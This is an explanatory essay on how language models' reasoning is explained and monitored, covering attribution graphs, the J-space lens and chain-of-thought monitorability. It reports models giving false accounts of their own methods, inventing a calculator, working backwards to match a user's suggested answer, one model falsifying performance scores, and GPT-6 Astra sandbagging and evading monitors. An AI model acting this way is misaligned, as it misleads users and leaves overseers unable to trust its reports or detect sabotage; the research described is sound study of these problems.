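In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. The second led it to a wrong sign in the coordinates of a point and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. When other language models were asked to pick out the important steps from the text alone, they did better than a simple baseline but well below the best score that measurement noise allowed. Training a model for the task helped considerably with wrong answers but much less with correct ones.

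Du and colleagues make the more doubtful claim that some problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". They infer this from responses in which the correct answer was likely from the first step. Turning on a small model's thinking mode raised the share of such responses from 24% to 61%. But this likelihood was estimated from completions that included all the remaining reasoning. A student who can reliably solve quadratic equations is already likely to succeed before she starts writing, but she still needs to do the working.

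*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) groups tests of faithfulness by whether they change the text (contextual), change the model's parameters (parametric), or examine its internal workings (mechanistic). It warns that the cases researchers use to check these tests are specific to particular tasks, and that training a model to score better on one test may not improve its score on another.

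### Tracing circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal activity to try to work out what it computes, without relying on the text it generates about itself. They continue the work of Erhan, Zeiler and others on image networks, and they face the same problem of distributed representations.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in roughly this way:

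1. Train a replacement model that approximately reproduces the activity of the network's units, using 30 million new units of which only a few are active at once. These new units, called features, often respond to a single recognisable concept.
2. Label the features by reading examples of text that activate them.
3. For one prompt, calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output, and drop the weak connections. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the computation.
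4. Check the graph by suppressing or swapping the features in the original model.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The replacement model is a surrogate that, unlike TREPAN's trees, has to imitate a network's internal activity as well as its answers.

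The method showed that a model had falsely explained how it did a simple sum. The model correctly gave 36 + 59 as 95. The graph showed two paths working in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but learned to add as training adjusted its weights, so its explanation need not match its method.

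In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found a different mechanism in three mid-sized models. The models represented numbers along a helix and appeared to add by rotating it, much like adding hours on a clock. Neither mechanism involves carrying the 1, and the two accounts may be partly compatible, because position along a helix can indicate a number's size while position around it can indicate a repeating property, such as the last digit.

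Lindsey and colleagues also compared a model's chains of thought with the circuits that produced them. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the circuit. When it required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. In another version of the cosine problem, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine.

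One of their examples closely resembles a MYCIN consultation. The model received a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache and high blood pressure. Asked to suggest one more symptom to ask about, it chose visual disturbances. The graph showed that the symptoms had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition, although the word was not in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder disorder. MYCIN would have given the hypothesis behind its question when the doctor typed WHY, but here the researchers had to build a second model and run experiments to find it. The graph also has the same gap as MYCIN's trace, because it shows that pregnancy counted towards preeclampsia but not why it should.

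The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured a small fraction of what the model did, and they didn't explain what determines which earlier words the network uses. People also labeled and grouped the features, so some of a graph's clarity comes from their choices. Tests on the original model are a more direct safeguard than the saliency maps of the previous decade usually had, but a mechanism that correctly predicts the results of a few interventions may still be incomplete.

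### Words inside the network

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which parts of a model's internal activity it can report. Their method, the Jacobian lens, uses slopes, as saliency maps do. Let h be the list of numbers that represents the text at one layer. For each layer ℓ they calculated

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

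over 1,000 prompts and over present and later positions in the text. J(ℓ) estimates how activity at that layer tends to affect the final layer, where the network chooses its words. Applying it to the activity at one moment gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to write, now or later.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test in which researchers prompted a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared on the lens's list partway through the network, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

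The patterns that the lens finds make up what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. It accounts for only about 6 to 7% of the variation in the typical representation of a concept, but has a large effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, the model silently chose an item from a category and then named it. Replacing the J-space part of the representation with that of another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for changing the rest of the representation by the same amount.

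This is evidence that some of a model's reports about itself depend on its internal state. It also suggests that such reports are limited, because much of the processing happens outside the J-space. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model identified a Spanish passage as French but continued it in fluent Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that part of the result follows from the method, since they built the lens to find activity that affects what the model writes. The spider example is stronger evidence than the naming experiment because the swap changed both the word and a conclusion drawn from it. The basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the network is mostly unreadable.

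Another difficulty is that a list of words is not an explanation. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a file of performance scores during a test, the lens showed "manipulation". Anthropic treats this as a sign of the model's intention, but the word alone doesn't show whether the model intended to manipulate or only recognized that the task involved manipulation. The paper also claims that the J-space resembles the workspace some neuroscientists think underlies conscious access. Anthropic invited outside commentaries, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache had helped develop the neuroscientific theory, and they exchanged questions with the Anthropic team while it was still revising the paper. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the result neither demonstrates subjective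 experience nor rules it out.

### What developers said in 2026

Developers use chains of thought to watch for misbehaviour as well as to explain answers. Monitorability is how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from the chain. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a chain that misdescribes much of the computation may still reveal a plan to cheat. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-signed a paper in mid-2025 that called chains of thought valuable but "fragile" for this purpose.

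In August 2026, OpenAI was expanding its monitoring of chains of thought, according to its account of its security measures. On 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) for a new model, GPT-6 Astra, reported that monitorability had decreased compared with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. The model's system card called the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

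OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. It also found no sign that the model concealed encoded reasoning in ordinary text. The results therefore show that Astra can conceal things from a monitor, but not that it usually does. However, developers need the monitor most when a model is misbehaving, and OpenAI concluded that they need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. Anthropic had made a similar argument in July, when it presented the J-space as a way to see reasoning that a model does not write down.

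Fortune (2026) reported that some outside researchers objected to Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that runs text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its work without writing anything. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

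### The return of dialogue

Language models have achieved one of the main aims of explanation research in the 1980s, which was to answer follow-up questions and adapt explanations to the user. Moore and Swartout's system needed a stored plan and a hand-built knowledge base to handle a follow-up "why?" in a narrow field. A language model can use the conversation so far to interpret such a question on almost any subject. It can also define a term, give a shorter answer, or explain the same diagnosis differently to a surgeon and to a patient, as Wallis and Shortliffe had wanted.

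But the designers of Explainable Expert Systems also required an explanation to come from the knowledge that had solved the problem. When a language model was asked how it had added 36 and 59, the kind of follow-up question they had in mind, its fluent reply described a method it hadn't used. In this respect a language model is closer to REX, though REX built its separate account from knowledge that people had deliberately entered.

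Language models give justifications again, but without a checked body of knowledge to support them. A model may well explain that tetracycline blackens children's teeth, because medical texts include that explanation. But no one has approved the statement as part of the model, and there is no entry to inspect or correct if it is wrong. Swartout caught the myxedema error because he had to derive each adjustment from a stated reason, whereas a language model can produce a reason without any such test. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it supplied "Pickleball", apparently as a plausible guess about an unfamiliar name. In its usual role as an assistant, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him, so training can reduce such guesses.

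One way to restore MYCIN's guarantee that the written steps are the computation is to have the model write a program instead of an argument. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues that translates a question into Python or Datalog, a logic language, and then runs the result. The network's translation of the question remains opaque, and the method works only for questions that can be stated formally. It would suit calculating a digitalis dose, but not answering Clancey's question of when saving a child's life is worth blackening the child's teeth.
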